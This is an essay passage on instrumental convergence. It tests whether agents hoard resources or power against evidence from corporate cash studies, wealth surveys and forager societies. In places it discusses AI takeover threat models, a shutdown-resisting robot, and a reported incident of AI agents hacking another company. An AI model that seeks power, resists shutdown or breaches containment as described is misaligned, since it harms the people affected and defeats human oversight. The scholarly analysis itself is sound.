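LeCun remains unworried. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, asked him about a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. He blamed badly designed containment and said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". Russell could say the same of his coffee robot, which resists being switched off because it has been told to fetch coffee.

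### The gap in the argument from evolution

Alex Turner, who was working on a mathematical theory of instrumental convergence at the time of the debate, criticised the article's logic in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*. Even if evolution always produces a survival instinct, it doesn't follow that something that didn't evolve will lack one. Rain makes the street wet, but a street can also be wet because somebody washed it. (Turner calls the mistake affirming the consequent, though it is usually called denying the antecedent.) He credits the article with raising one good question, about why an objective that people choose should reward power-seeking. He thinks the debaters should have asked how likely it is that seeking power is an agent's best course, given its surroundings and the objectives it might have. Tarsney's propositions are one attempt to answer this question.

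Other critics dispute the premise that AI systems escape natural selection. Dan Hendrycks argues that AI systems already meet the minimal conditions for it because they vary, some spread more than others, and later versions inherit their features. Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that this looks more like domestication, in which breeders with foresight can select for docility. They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems reproducing without human supervision could become dangerous.

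Turner criticizes what Zador and LeCun infer about machines, so people may still hoard because of how they evolved. That would weaken the human evidence for instrumental convergence, but it would not be evidence against the thesis.

### Jensen on managers and spare cash

The economic version starts from the agency problem between a company's managers and its shareholders. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) defined the resulting losses as agency costs, and *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (Jensen, 1986) applied the idea to cash. *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen* (Stulz, 2025) calls Jensen's work on agency the cornerstone of modern corporate finance.

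Free cash flow is the cash that a company has left after funding every project worth more than it costs. Suppose a company takes in 100 million dollars and has 60 million dollars' worth of projects that will earn more than the 10% a year its shareholders could get elsewhere at similar risk. The other 40 million is free cash flow. If the managers put it into a venture that returns 6% a year for ever, the venture is worth

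$$\frac{0.06 \times 40}{0.10} = 24$$

million dollars, and the shareholders have lost 16 million. A chief executive who owns 1% of the shares bears 160,000 dollars of that loss. If running a larger company raises her pay by 50,000 dollars a year, she comes out ahead within five years.

Jensen gives several reasons why managers would rather keep the money. Paying it out shrinks the resources they control. It also makes them more likely to need new money from investors later, and investors will then examine their plans. Growth brings higher pay, and it creates senior posts for companies that reward middle managers with promotion. Managers also want to keep their jobs, and Shleifer and Vishny describe in *Management Entrenchment* how managers do this by becoming costly to replace.

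Jensen's main example is the oil industry. Crude prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, but consumption then fell, which left the companies with a lot of cash and excess capacity. They kept spending heavily on exploration, even though estimates Jensen cites put the return at 90 cents or less per dollar. They also bought businesses they knew little about. Mobil bought a retailer, for instance, and Exxon bought an office equipment maker. Jensen admits that bad luck explains some of the losses, and he chose an industry that suited his argument.

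Share prices provide broader evidence. When companies issued debt in exchange for ordinary shares, their share prices rose by 21.9% over two days, and when they issued shares in exchange for debt, prices fell by 9.9%. Jensen attributes this to debt committing managers to pay out cash. Managers can cut a dividend, but lenders can take the company to bankruptcy court if it misses an interest payment. He accepts that the price changes are also partly due to tax, because interest reduces a company's tax bill.

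The oil companies spent the money, so they weren't hoarding in the ordinary sense. Jensen's argument is about managers keeping control of resources, and holding idle cash is only one way to do that.

### Which holdings this view predicts

Jensen disagrees most sharply with the instrumental reading about which companies will keep too much cash. If companies hold cash as a means to their goals, those with uncertain income and many good projects should hold the most. Jensen expects the worst problems in companies with plenty of cash coming in and few good projects, where another dollar is least useful to the company.

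Oversight should also reduce hoarding. A company with heavy debts or a real threat of takeover should retain less cash than a similar company without them, and economists have tested this. A low cash balance doesn't rule out an agency problem, though, because badly supervised managers may have spent the money on acquisitions. The economist William Niskanen made a related argument about the heads of government agencies, who gain from larger budgets.

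Tax rules can produce hoards without any conflict between managers and owners. If a government taxes profits when a company pays them out but not while it keeps them, the shareholders themselves may want the company to delay payouts. Such a hoard is a sensible response to the tax, and it should shrink if the government repeals the tax and the company's risks stay the same.

Status rewards are harder to measure. If people accumulate partly for status, they should keep more when others can see and compare what they have. For example, a university whose rivals publish their endowments might save more than one that faces the same risks but whose rivals keep theirs private.

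Even on this view, the usefulness of resources should somewhat affect how much institutions hoard. A manager whose company runs out of money will probably lose her job, so even a selfish manager has reason to hold more cash when the risks are greater.

### When the manager is the agent

Jensen cites Gordon Donaldson's study of 12 large American companies, whose managers tried to maximise "corporate wealth" rather than the company's value to its owners. Corporate wealth meant the cash, credit and other purchasing power at the managers' disposal. The instrumental convergence thesis would predict something close to this if each manager is the agent. One manager might want to enter a new market and another to avoid layoffs, and purchasing power would help both.

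Unused resources can also help managers. In *The Financial Objective in the Widely Held Corporation* (1981), Jack Treynor compares a company's untapped borrowing capacity to political influence. Managers need the cooperation of workers and customers, and they can win it more easily if the company can still borrow more. A manager may therefore want to keep some of that capacity in reserve even when the shareholders would rather she used it.

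Both readings can be true of the same hoard, because they can explain different parts of it. Evolution may be the reason a manager wants status, while she keeps the company's cash because she has correctly worked out that a bigger company will bring her status. Keeping the cash is then an ordinary instrumental goal, even though the final goal it serves is inherited. In such a case the agency problem is an example of Goal Pursuit, not an alternative to it. However, managers who all want pay and status provide little evidence about agents with very different goals.

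The economic version is also less reassuring about machines than the psychological one. An artificial agent might have no desire for status, but an agency problem can still arise whenever the agent controls resources on someone else's behalf, has goals that differ from theirs, and works under weak oversight.

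## The view that most people and organisations stop at enough

On the third reading of the human record, hoards attract attention because they are unusual. Most people could gather more money or influence than they do, but do other things instead. A person might hold back because getting more would take too much effort or money, because it would damage something else she cares about, or because she already has all she wants. Only the third is stopping at enough in the full sense, but defenders of this view draw on all three explanations.

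### When power costs more than it is worth

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) argues that seizing power is rarely worth the effort. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, such as human extinction.) She wants some good romance, among other things, and taking over the universe would probably help if it took no effort or resources, but it would take so much of both that she finds the idea laughable. She thinks that whether seizing power is the best route to a goal is a quantitative question, and that for almost every human goal the answer is "not remotely".

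Some invented numbers show how the quantities work. Suppose a woman has a 60% chance of finding a good partner in the next few years. Ruling her country would raise it to 90%, while a failed coup would cut it to 20%, mostly because she would be in prison. If the coup succeeds with probability $p$, it improves her chances only when

$$0.9p + 0.2(1 - p) > 0.6$$

so she would need better than a 57% chance of success. Now suppose that a failed coup would cost her almost nothing and leave her with a 59% chance of finding a partner. A 4% chance of success would then be enough.

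She has the same goal in both cases, and the only difference is how much she must give up to gain power. Such restraint is therefore mostly evidence about how much humans must give up to gain power. It counts against the claim that agents seek power no matter what they must give up, but Bostrom doesn't make that claim. We can infer little from it about an agent that could gain power while giving up little.

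Grace agrees that an AI system would probably find it easier to take over than she would, but she doubts that the difference is large enough to turn a laughable plan into the obvious best one. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, answer that people will keep building more capable systems to achieve harder objectives, until some system is able to overpower humanity. Their argument gives a reason to expect takeover to become easier, but it doesn't settle how much easier it would have to become to be the best plan for a typical goal. They think that plans for very hard objectives would usually involve gathering resources, and they admit that they rely more on intuition than on calculation for this.

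Deadlines also limit which resources are worth gathering. Omohundro's chess robot had the goal of winning as many games as possible, so it had reason to save up for tutors and faster processors. Grace points out that a player who cares most about winning her current timed game should not spend the time building up resources to improve her chess. Most human goals fall between the two. Grace says people plan years ahead, but rarely a hundred years. Jenner and Treutlein reply that a horizon of a few years would be long enough for a system that could take over within one year.

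Thorstad says he refrains from robbing banks because he values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare, not because of the cost or risk. He may bend these scruples from time to time, but he would not abandon them even for a great gain. An agent like this would refrain from crime even if it became free and safe.

Some evidence suggests that many people stop at enough, at least in small matters. Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues (2019), in *Civic Honesty Around the Globe*, had assistants hand in more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets at hotels, banks and other public places in 40 countries. Staff contacted the owner about 40% of the time when the wallet held no money, and about 51% of the time when it held roughly 13 dollars. People who cared only about money would have kept the wallets with money more often than those without. However, the sums were small, and about half of the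 staff never contacted the owner.

Thorstad's argument puts limits on how people get resources but not on how much they get. He says he very much hopes to be paid every month, and nothing in the argument implies that he would turn down further pay once his salary reached a certain level. Someone with all of his scruples could therefore become extremely rich and remain so for life.

### How much money people say they want

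In *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, Bain and Bongiorno (2022) looked for the point at which people have enough. They asked 7,860 people in 42 community samples to imagine their "absolutely ideal life" and how much money they would want in it. Participants answered by choosing a prize in an imaginary lottery. The prizes started at 10,000 dollars and rose tenfold at each step to 100 billion dollars, which would have made the winner the richest person in the world at the time.

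Every prize in the lottery had the same odds. In *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?*, Bain (2022) explains that he and Bongiorno chose a lottery because participants might otherwise have thought about the long hours, risky investments or crimes that a fortune can require. The design therefore removes the drawbacks of seeking wealth that Grace's argument relies on, and most of the scruples that Thorstad's relies on.

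Bain reports in *Is modern economics built on a lie?* that fewer than a quarter of people chose the largest sum offered, 100 billion dollars, which people with unlimited wants should all have chosen. The proportion ranged from 8% to 39% across countries, with the UK below 20% and Indonesia near the top. In 86% of the countries most people chose 10 million dollars or less, and in India and Russia most chose 1 million or less. A country's level of economic development made no clear difference.

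These answers are a problem for the first reading. Tarsney's results imply that any agent with preferences would take free money if having more money improved its prospects whatever its goals were. Most of these people turned free money down, presumably because they thought a very large fortune would do them no good or would make their lives worse.

Other experiments suggest that many people expect extreme wealth to make their lives worse. Haesevoets, Dierckx and Van Hiel (2022), in *Do people believe that you can have too much money?*, asked 275 people in the UK to imagine winning one of five sums, from £1,000 to £10 trillion. Expected happiness rose with the sum up to £10 million and then fell. Although winners could give the surplus away, participants may have imagined that publicity and requests from relatives would come first.

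However, 10 million dollars is far more than nearly all of Bain and Bongiorno's participants are ever likely to own. A person with 50,000 dollars who would stop at 10 million may spend her whole life behaving exactly like a person who would never stop. The survey is decent evidence that most people's wants have a limit, but very little evidence that people stop accumulating at the levels of wealth they actually reach.

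The way researchers ask the question also affects the answer. In the last of their five studies, Haesevoets and colleagues had 349 people rate each sum separately and also choose between sums in pairs. On the separate ratings, 194 people were in a group whose expected happiness levelled off at 10 million pounds and stayed flat up to 100 billion. When the same 194 people chose between pairs, 75 were in a group that kept preferring the larger sum up to a trillion pounds, and 94 were in a group whose preference peaked at around a billion. Some people who seem to have had enough are therefore nearly, but not completely, indifferent to having more. They would take more money if offered it, but might not do extra work to get it.

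Economists objected to the survey for a different reason, arguing that earlier research had already shown that people's wants are insatiable. They cited the economist Richard Easterlin, who used American surveys from 1975 to 1991 that asked people which of ten goods, such as a second car or a vacation home, they had and which they wanted. Easterlin concluded that as incomes rose, people kept wanting about two more of the goods than they had.

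Bain and Bongiorno (2024), in *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, reanalysed the same surveys and included all 11,865 respondents, whereas Easterlin had used selected groups. About a third had no unfulfilled wants on the list, and people with higher incomes had fewer unfulfilled wants on average. Only about half said they wanted a lot of money, or a job that paid much more than average.

The reanalysis weakens Easterlin's evidence but does less to establish the opposite. A rich person could own all ten goods and still want a yacht. Easterlin's claim is also about whether one person's wants grow as she gets richer, and comparing richer people with poorer people doesn't show that. Bain reports that a journal editor, also an economics professor, rejected the paper partly because very few economists seriously believe that wants have no limit. If the editor is right, the 2022 survey refuted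 a claim that few people who write for journals believe, although it is common in textbooks.

### Weber's mower

The sociologist Max Weber described what farm workers did, rather than what they said they would do, when offered a higher rate of pay. In *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism* (1905), he wrote that employers at harvest time paid by the amount of work done, and often raised the rate to get the crop in before the weather turned. Surprisingly often, he reported, the workers responded by doing less. In his example, a man mowed 2½ acres a day at 1 mark an acre. When the rate rose to 1¼ marks, he could easily have mowed 3 acres and earned 3¾ marks, but he mowed 2 acres and earned the 2½ marks he was used to.

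Weber calls this attitude traditionalism. In his view people "by nature" want to live as they are accustomed to living and to earn as much as that takes, rather than to earn more and more.

An economist could say that the mower traded extra earnings for rest. At a higher rate, he gives up more money for each hour he rests, which is a reason to work more, but he also earns his usual wage sooner, which is a reason to work less. Someone who wanted more of both money and rest would usually take some of each, for instance by mowing 2¼ acres and earning about 2.8 marks. Weber's mower took the whole raise as rest, so another mark must have been worth very little to him.

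The example is suspiciously neat, though. Weber doesn't say where the man worked or how many others did the same, and a labourer in a village with little to buy may have had few uses for extra money. *Do Workers Work More if Wages Are High?* (Fehr and Goette, 2007) reports a more mixed response from bicycle messengers in Zurich, whose commission was raised by 25% for four weeks. They did slightly less work per shift, as people with a daily target might, but took on enough extra shifts to do more work overall.

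Weber didn't think contentment was fixed in human nature. He says greed is as old as human history and describes traditionalism as an attitude that capitalism had to overcome. If he is right, how much people accumulate depends heavily on what their society has taught them to expect. That makes it harder to treat either hoarding or stopping as the natural behaviour of capable agents.

### Societies that store little

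In 1982 the anthropologist James Woodburn described whole societies that accumulate very little. *Fiercely Egalitarian* (Thomson, Lew-Levy and colleagues, 2025) summarises his distinction between two kinds of hunter-gatherer economy. In an "immediate-return" society, people eat or share food soon after they get it. Anybody can use the materials needed to make tools and shelter, people don't customarily inherit property, and they move so often that they can own only what they can carry. The Hadza of Tanzania are a standard example. In a "delayed-return" society, people put work into things that benefit them later, store food, and own valuable assets.

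Woodburn's account suggests that these societies are not whole populations that have stopped at enough, though they first look that way. He argued that people have to keep asserting equality, and that it doesn't result simply from a lack of ambition. If a hunter boasts about his kill, the others may mock both him and the meat. Anyone with a surplus faces constant demands to share it, and the group may shun a person who keeps refusing.

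Thomson and colleagues searched ethnographic records for levelling practices and analysed 666 observations of four African hunter-gatherer groups. In the three groups closer to the immediate-return type, people formed coalitions to suppress anyone who tried to dominate. The group closer to the delayed-return type used fewer levelling practices. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm thinks that humans tend to seek status and dominance, and that in these societies the majority unites to hold ambitious people down. On his account, the lack of hoarding is evidence that punishment is effective, not that people have no wish to hoard.

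Hoarding food is also hard for people who must carry everything they own. In the earlier cash example, raising the yearly cost of holding a dollar from 2 cents to 15 would cut the prudent reserve from 90 million dollars to 25 million, and a cost of 20 cents or more would cut it to zero. Meat that rots within days is comparable to cash with a holding cost at the high end of that range.

Sharing may also serve partly as a reserve. Anthropologists have described surplus food as stored "in the bellies of neighbours", since a hunter who shares today can expect a share when his own luck fails. Woodburn disagreed, and later argued that this kind of sharing is not a form of exchange. If sharing works even partly as insurance, these societies hold little because more would be of little use to them, as the instrumental reading predicts.

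Later writers have questioned how typical Woodburn's societies are. Manvir Singh and Luke Glowacki argued in 2022 that present-day foragers often live in marginal places and deal with farming neighbours, so they may be a poor guide to the distant past. They and others, including David Graeber and David Wengrow, point to foragers who settled, stored food and developed strong hierarchies without farming. Thomson and colleagues' first search covered hunter-gatherers worldwide, and the 400 paragraphs they coded described hierarchy more often than equality. They then turned to Africa, where equality is strongest. Woodburn's cases show that people can live for generations without accumulating much, but they don't show that most people would.

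### Telling contentment from constraint

Defenders of the instrumental reading can reply that most restraint occurs because accumulating more is difficult or likely to be punished. If so, people should accumulate more when the difficulty or the risk of punishment falls, whereas contented people should carry on as before. A researcher could test this by studying foragers who settle beside a reliable source of food, or towns where a new bank makes saving safer. The contrast between immediate-return and delayed-return societies already supports the constraint explanation, although those societies differ in many other ways. The imaginary lottery supports the contentment explanation, since it removed the difficulty and most people still chose a modest prize.

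Nobody can run this test on power over a whole country or the world. Almost no one has been in a position to seize such power easily and safely, so the restraint of ordinary people is very weak evidence of what they would do if they could.

Researchers could also check whether people go on to accumulate more than they say they want. They would ask people how much is enough, wait until some of them have it, and see whether those people work less, save less or give more away. If Easterlin is right, many would then name a higher figure. Few people will reach 10 million dollars, but many households could reach the survey's lower prizes, and studying real lottery winners would be quicker.

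### When a minority never stops

Even if most people stop at enough, the few who don't may end up with most of the resources. Suppose 100 people each have 1 million dollars that earns 5% a year. Eighty are satisfied and spend the income, while the other 20 reinvest all of it. Those 20 start with 20% of the wealth and have 74% after 50 years and 97% after 100.

Weber tells a story about Jacob Fugger, a German merchant and banker of the early sixteenth century. A retired associate, whom Weber doesn't name, urged Fugger to retire too, since he had made enough and should let others have a chance. Fugger answered that he wanted to make money as long as he could, and he became one of the richest men in Europe.

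This reply is consistent with the lottery survey, because a sizeable minority in every country chose the top prize. It is also consistent with today's wealth inequality. Thomson and colleagues cite an estimate that the richest 1% own 44.5% of the world's wealth. But inheritance, luck and differences in returns would produce great inequality even if everyone had the same wants.

A better test would follow people with limited and unlimited wants for several decades and compare their wealth. The survey offers an early hint that wanting more may not do much to make people rich. If unlimited wants reliably made people rich, the richest participants should have chosen the top prize more often, but Bain says the answers didn't vary meaningfully with socioeconomic status. This evidence is weak because community samples contain few very rich people, and because participants with unlimited wants tended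 to be younger and had had less time to get rich.

The majority who have enough can also stop the others from keeping what they gather. The hunter-gatherers Woodburn describes do this with ridicule and demands for food, and larger societies use taxes and competition law. Grace similarly argues that corporations seek power and cause problems, but that other organised groups have so far kept those problems under control. Gains from reinvestment therefore keep compounding only while the people who have stopped accumulating leave everyone else alone.

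Organisations may be less likely than people to stop accumulating voluntarily. A shareholder who has all the money she wants can sell her shares to someone who wants more, and a contented chief executive can retire and be replaced by an ambitious one. A company could therefore keep accumulating for a century even if everyone who ever owned or worked for it stopped at 10 million dollars.

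## Whether companies hold more cash than a prudent reserve

Public companies report their cash every quarter, so economists can compare what thousands of them hold with what each is likely to need. In this literature, "cash" includes Treasury bills and other securities that a company can sell quickly. Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith (2004) report in *Corporate Governance and the Value of Cash Holdings* that American companies' cash equaled about 10% of national output in 2003. The median public company kept more than 12% of its assets in cash that year, up from 5.4% in 1990. Whether this money is a hoard depends on why the companies keep it.

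### Four reasons to keep cash

Every company needs some cash for everyday payments. If it kept all its money in bonds, it would have to sell some, and pay a fee, whenever a bill arrived. In 1952 the economist William Baumol worked out the cheapest balance for a company that pays its bills at a steady rate. If the company pays out $T$ dollars a year, each sale of bonds costs a fixed fee $b$, and each dollar of cash loses interest at a rate $i$, its average balance should be

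$$\sqrt{\frac{bT}{2i}}$$

With a fee of 500 dollars and an interest rate of 2%, a company that pays out 100 million dollars a year should hold about 1.1 million in cash on average. One that pays out 10 billion should hold about 11 million, only ten times as much, though its payments are a hundred times larger. Everyday payments therefore explain very little of the cash that the largest companies hold.

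Precaution, the reason for a prudent reserve, explains more, and it should matter most to companies that do a lot of research. Outside investors can't easily judge a half-finished drug, so they may offer less for the company's shares than its managers think the shares are worth. The managers may then drop the drug rather than sell at that price. A bank's promise to lend is a poor substitute for cash because, as Opler and colleagues point out, the bank may withdraw it when the company needs it most.

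Tax gave multinationals another reason to hold cash. Until the end of 2017, the US government taxed most of an American company's foreign profits only when the company brought them home. Suppose a subsidiary in Ireland earned 100 million dollars and paid 12.5 million in Irish tax. If the company brought the other 87.5 million home, it would owe a further 22.5 million in US tax, raising the total to the US rate of 35%. A company with no urgent use for the money at home could leave it in Ireland and hope that Congress would lower the rate.

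The last reason is the agency problem. Managers may keep cash to protect their jobs and avoid investors' scrutiny, even when shareholders would rather have the money.

| Reason for holding cash | Who should hold most, relative to size | What should make holdings fall |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday payments | Small companies | Cheaper trading in securities, higher interest rates |
| Precaution | Companies with risky income, heavy research or poor access to lenders | Steadier income, easier borrowing |
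| Tax | Multinationals with profits in low-tax countries | A lower tax on bringing profits home |
| Agency problem | Companies whose managers have little to fear from takeovers or large shareholders | Closer oversight |

Companies may also hold cash without anyone having chosen the amount. A company that borrows a dollar and keeps it in the bank is roughly as well off as before, so managers might let cash build up in good years and run down in bad ones without caring much about the level. If they all did, corporate cash holdings would not be evidence of what anyone wants.

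### Which companies hold the most

Opler and colleagues tested these predictions on 87,117 annual accounts of American companies from 1971 to 1994. They left out banks and utilities but kept companies that later disappeared, which reduces survivorship bias. The median company held cash equal to 6.5% of its other assets. The average was 17%, because a minority held far more.

The companies that hold the most cash look much as the precautionary explanation predicts. The quarter of companies with the most cash for their size spent 5.5% of their sales on research, compared with 1.5% for the quarter with the least. The companies with the most cash were also smaller and were in industries with less predictable income. In 1994, companies with an investment-grade credit rating, which can borrow easily, held about 40% less cash than otherwise similar companies without one.

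Companies held more cash where it was more useful to them, which is decent support for the instrumental reading. But the characteristics that Opler and colleagues measured explained only about 22% of the variation between companies. Some of the rest must come from needs that the accounts don't show, such as a looming lawsuit, and some may come from the finance director's temperament.

Companies also behaved as if they had a target for cash. When their cash moved away from its usual or predicted level, they tended to close between a fifth and a third of the gap within a year. This test used only the 1,048 companies with complete records for the whole period, so it leaves out the ones that failed. Cash rose and fell more closely with a company's surplus when the company was already above its target, which suggests that managers correct a shortage more readily than they pay out an excess.

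The evidence for an agency problem was weaker. In the 1994 data, companies with defences against takeover held no more cash than others. Managers also did not spend a surplus quickly. Among companies with more cash than the model predicted, the surplus averaged 58% of other assets in the top quarter and 1.2% in the bottom quarter, yet the top quarter spent only about 1.4% of assets more on buildings and equipment than the bottom quarter. Of the companies that entered the top quarter, 39% were in it five years later.

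Companies that lost a large cash surplus quickly had usually lost it because their business did badly. Those that fell from the top quarter of companies by surplus cash to the bottom quarter within a year had an operating cash outflow of about 10% of their assets that year. Covering such an outflow is arguably what a reserve is for, but Opler and colleagues suggest that the cash may have allowed managers to put off changes the company needed. They conclude that managers build up excess cash when they have the chance, apparently because their precautionary motive is "excessively strong".

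Their method can't show whether companies as a group hold too much cash. They count as excess whatever a company holds above the level their model predicts for similar companies, so the average excess in any year is zero by construction. If every company in America held twice its prudent reserve, their method would not show it.

The carmaker Chrysler shows that a company can hold far more cash than usual without being imprudent. It held 5.1 billion dollars in 1994, of which the model classed about 1.2 billion as normal and more than 3.9 billion as excess. In 1996 Chrysler settled a dispute with Kirk Kerkorian, an investor who had tried to take it over, by promising to return any cash above 7.5 billion dollars to shareholders. Kerkorian stood to gain from a payout, but he still accepted a reserve about six times the model's normal level. Car sales collapse in recessions, and Chrysler had needed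 government loan guarantees to survive the one that began in 1980.

### Why the average company came to hold more

Bates, Kahle and Stulz (2009) report in *Why Do U.S. Firms Hold So Much More Cash* that the average American industrial company held 10.5% of its assets in cash in 1980 and 23.2% in 2006, when it could have paid off all its debts with its cash. They attribute the rise mainly to riskier income, smaller inventories, less money owed by customers, and more spending on research. They found no consistent evidence that agency problems contributed.

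If they are right, the instrumental reading passes a second test, because companies held more cash as their need for it grew. But part of the rise may come from companies replacing inventory with cash rather than from extra caution. A company that cuts its stock of spare parts from three months' supply to one can hold the difference in cash and be no safer than before. The average also counts every company equally, so many new small biotechnology companies living on investors' money would raise it even if no older company held more cash.

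Pinkowitz, Stulz and Williamson examined in two later papers whether companies went beyond this pattern after the 2008 financial crisis. *Multinationals and the High Cash Holdings Puzzle* (2012) defined normal cash as what a company with the same characteristics would have held in the late 1990s. By that standard, abnormal cash after the crisis averaged 1.86% of assets. *Is there a U.S. high cash holdings puzzle after the financial crisis?* (2013) put abnormal cash at 10% of all the cash that companies held, which was 87% more than before the crisis. Abnormal holdings rose about as much in other advanced countries.

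Roughly nine-tenths of the cash was therefore what we would expect from the pattern of the late 1990s, though nobody has shown that companies held the right amount then. The remaining tenth is harder to attribute to prudence, because the American increase came mainly from highly profitable companies, which are among the least likely to run short. It looks more like money that companies took in and didn't pay out.

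### Cash kept abroad for tax

Many of the most profitable companies were multinationals, which had a tax reason not to pay the money out. Foley, Hartzell and colleagues (2006), in *Why do firms hold so much cash?*, compared companies that would have faced different tax bills for bringing their foreign profits home. When the potential bill was one standard deviation larger, the ratio of cash to other assets was 7.9% higher (about 10.8% instead of 10%, for example).

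The location of the cash is stronger evidence than that rather modest effect. Companies kept it abroad, in the subsidiaries whose profits would have cost the most to bring home, whereas a company saving for emergencies would want the money wherever an emergency might happen. The effect on these subsidiaries was also stronger for companies that had little trouble raising money at home, and so could afford to leave their own money abroad.

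Pinkowitz and colleagues found that the tax on bringing profits home could not explain the growth in multinationals' cash holdings, which was associated with research spending instead. The two explanations are hard to separate because a company that owns valuable patents can assign them to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and collect the profits there. The companies with the most research to protect therefore often had the most tax to avoid.

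The 2017 tax reform provided a better test. Congress imposed a one-off tax on the profits companies had built up abroad, whether or not they brought the money home. The rate was 15.5% for the part they held in cash. After that, they could bring most foreign profits home without paying further federal tax. This largely removed the reason for keeping cash abroad, while the companies' need for a reserve stayed much the same.

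Companies responded quickly. Michael Smolyansky, Gustavo Suarez and Alexandra Tabova, economists at the Federal Reserve, estimated that American companies brought home 777 billion dollars in 2018, about 78% of the cash they held abroad. The largest holders sharply increased their share buybacks, but it was less clear that they invested more.

Apple is the best-known case. At the end of 2017 it held $285 billion in cash, more than 90% of it abroad. It also owed about $122 billion, partly because borrowing was cheaper than bringing the money home. After the 2017 US tax reform, Apple announced that it would aim, over time, to hold no more cash than it owed. By September 2025 its cash had fallen to about $132 billion, although its yearly profit had more than doubled.

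Managers who wanted to accumulate cash for its own sake would have found another reason to keep it after the tax law changed. Apple's managers paid out much of theirs, so a large part of the hoard was probably a sensible response to the old tax rule that also served shareholders. The test is imperfect because the same law cut the tax rate on profits from 35% to 21%, which gave companies more to pay out. Moving cash from Dublin to California also doesn't reduce a hoard unless the company spends it or returns it to shareholders.

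### What a dollar of cash is worth to shareholders

Share prices offer another way to look for excess cash. If investors trust managers to pay out money the company doesn't need, an extra dollar of cash should add about a dollar to the company's market value. It should add less if investors expect managers to waste it, and more if the company is short of cash and would find it expensive to raise more.

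Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith applied this idea to 1,958 American companies between 1990 and 2003. They judged how closely shareholders could control managers, mainly by counting legal defences against takeover and adding up the large blocks of shares that institutions owned. An extra dollar of cash was worth $0.87 in the worst-governed third of companies and $1.23 in the best-governed third when they measured governance by large shareholdings, and $0.38 and $1.54 when they measured it by takeover defences. The published version, *Corporate governance and the value of cash holdings* (2007), gave a range of $0.42 to $0.88 for badly governed companies.

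However, badly governed companies with strong takeover defences typically used up more than half of their excess cash within five years, while companies exposed to takeover largely kept theirs. When badly governed companies drew down a large surplus, their return on assets later fell.

In *Corporate governance and firm cash holdings in the US*, Harford, Mansi and Maxwell (2008) likewise found that companies with weaker governance had smaller cash reserves. Those that did have excess cash spent more on acquisitions and equipment, and had lower profits and market values. When weakly governed companies returned money to shareholders, they preferred buybacks to higher dividends, because a buyback doesn't commit them to paying again next year.

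If poorly controlled managers spend cash before it builds up, the American companies with the most cash are a poor place to look for the agency problem. Cash that a company has held for years may even be a sign that someone is monitoring its managers.

Harford and colleagues limit this conclusion to the United States. Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith cite their earlier study with Henri Servaes, in which they found that companies hold more cash in countries where investors have weak legal protection. Takeovers may explain the difference. An American manager who hoards cash attracts bidders, since a buyer can use that cash to help pay for the company. In some other countries, takeovers are rare, so managers can hoard with little risk of one.

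The dollar values need more caution than the findings about spending. Halford, McConnell and colleagues (2014), in *Existing Methods Provide Unreliable Estimates of the Marginal Value of Cash*, start from the fact that a company can always try to raise a dollar from investors instead. If raising money uses up 8% of the proceeds, which is at the high end for an established company selling new shares, then getting one dollar costs

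$$\frac{1}{1 - 0.08} \approx 1.09$$

dollars, and an extra dollar already in the bank should be worth about that much at most. Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith's published estimates for well-governed companies were 1.27 and 1.62 dollars. The higher one would mean that an average well-governed company loses 38% of whatever it raises, which is hard to believe.

Halford and colleagues also checked whether the method gives about the same value for a dollar gained as for a dollar lost, as it should. It gave $1.07 for companies whose cash was rising and $0.15 for companies whose cash was falling. The researchers suspect that the method attributes some of the effect of good or bad news to cash. For example, a successful product raises both a company's cash and its share price, and the method counts part of the product's value as the value of the cash.

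Their criticism weakens the dollar figures more than the comparison between companies. Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith also used a second method, based on the ratio of a company's market value to the book value of its assets, and again found that poor governance cut the value of excess cash by about half. The evidence on how badly governed companies used their cash doesn't depend on either method.

Halford and colleagues add that a higher value can be a bad sign, because a dollar of cash valued at much more than a dollar is a sign of shortage. If the estimates for well-governed companies were right, those companies would be holding too little cash, which would weaken the case for using corporate cash as proof of hoarding.

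### Slack that nobody planned

Cash is only one form of slack, which is the money, staff or time an organisation has beyond what its present output requires. Richard Cyert and James March made the idea central to *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). In their account, a company pays people somewhat more than it must and lets departments grow in good years, then cuts back in bad ones. This slack helps the company survive even if nobody intends it as a reserve.

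The main test of the instrumental reading is whether companies hold more cash where it is more useful. That pattern wouldn't by itself show that managers built up cash because it was useful, since companies in risky industries that happened to build up cash may have lasted longer than those that didn't. Including failed companies in the sample doesn't remove this problem, because the survivors contribute more years of accounts.

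Slack may also give people room to try things, a benefit that the prudent reserve leaves out. In *Is Slack Good or Bad for Innovation?* (1996), Nitin Nohria and Ranjay Gulati asked managers in 264 departments of two multinational companies how much output would suffer if their department lost a tenth of its staff's time or of its budget. The smaller the expected loss of output, the more slack the department had. They found the most innovation at moderate levels of slack, since people with too little could not experiment and those with too much lost the discipline to drop bad projects.

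The study relied on managers' own estimates, and the causation could run the other way if companies reward inventive departments with bigger budgets. But if the finding is roughly right, a company that depends on new products should hold a larger reserve than it needs to cover shortfalls, up to some limit that can't be determined from its balance sheet.

### Berkshire Hathaway and the AI data centres

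Berkshire Hathaway, the conglomerate that Warren Buffett ran until the end of 2025, is a famous example of a company that hoards cash. At the end of September 2025 it held about 382 billion dollars in cash and Treasury bills. Unusually, Berkshire has stated a minimum reserve. Buffett told shareholders in his letter for 2021 that it would always hold more than 30 billion dollars. Much of the other 350 billion is best understood as a bet on the value of being able to spend it later, since Berkshire had announced no plans to use anything close to that amount.

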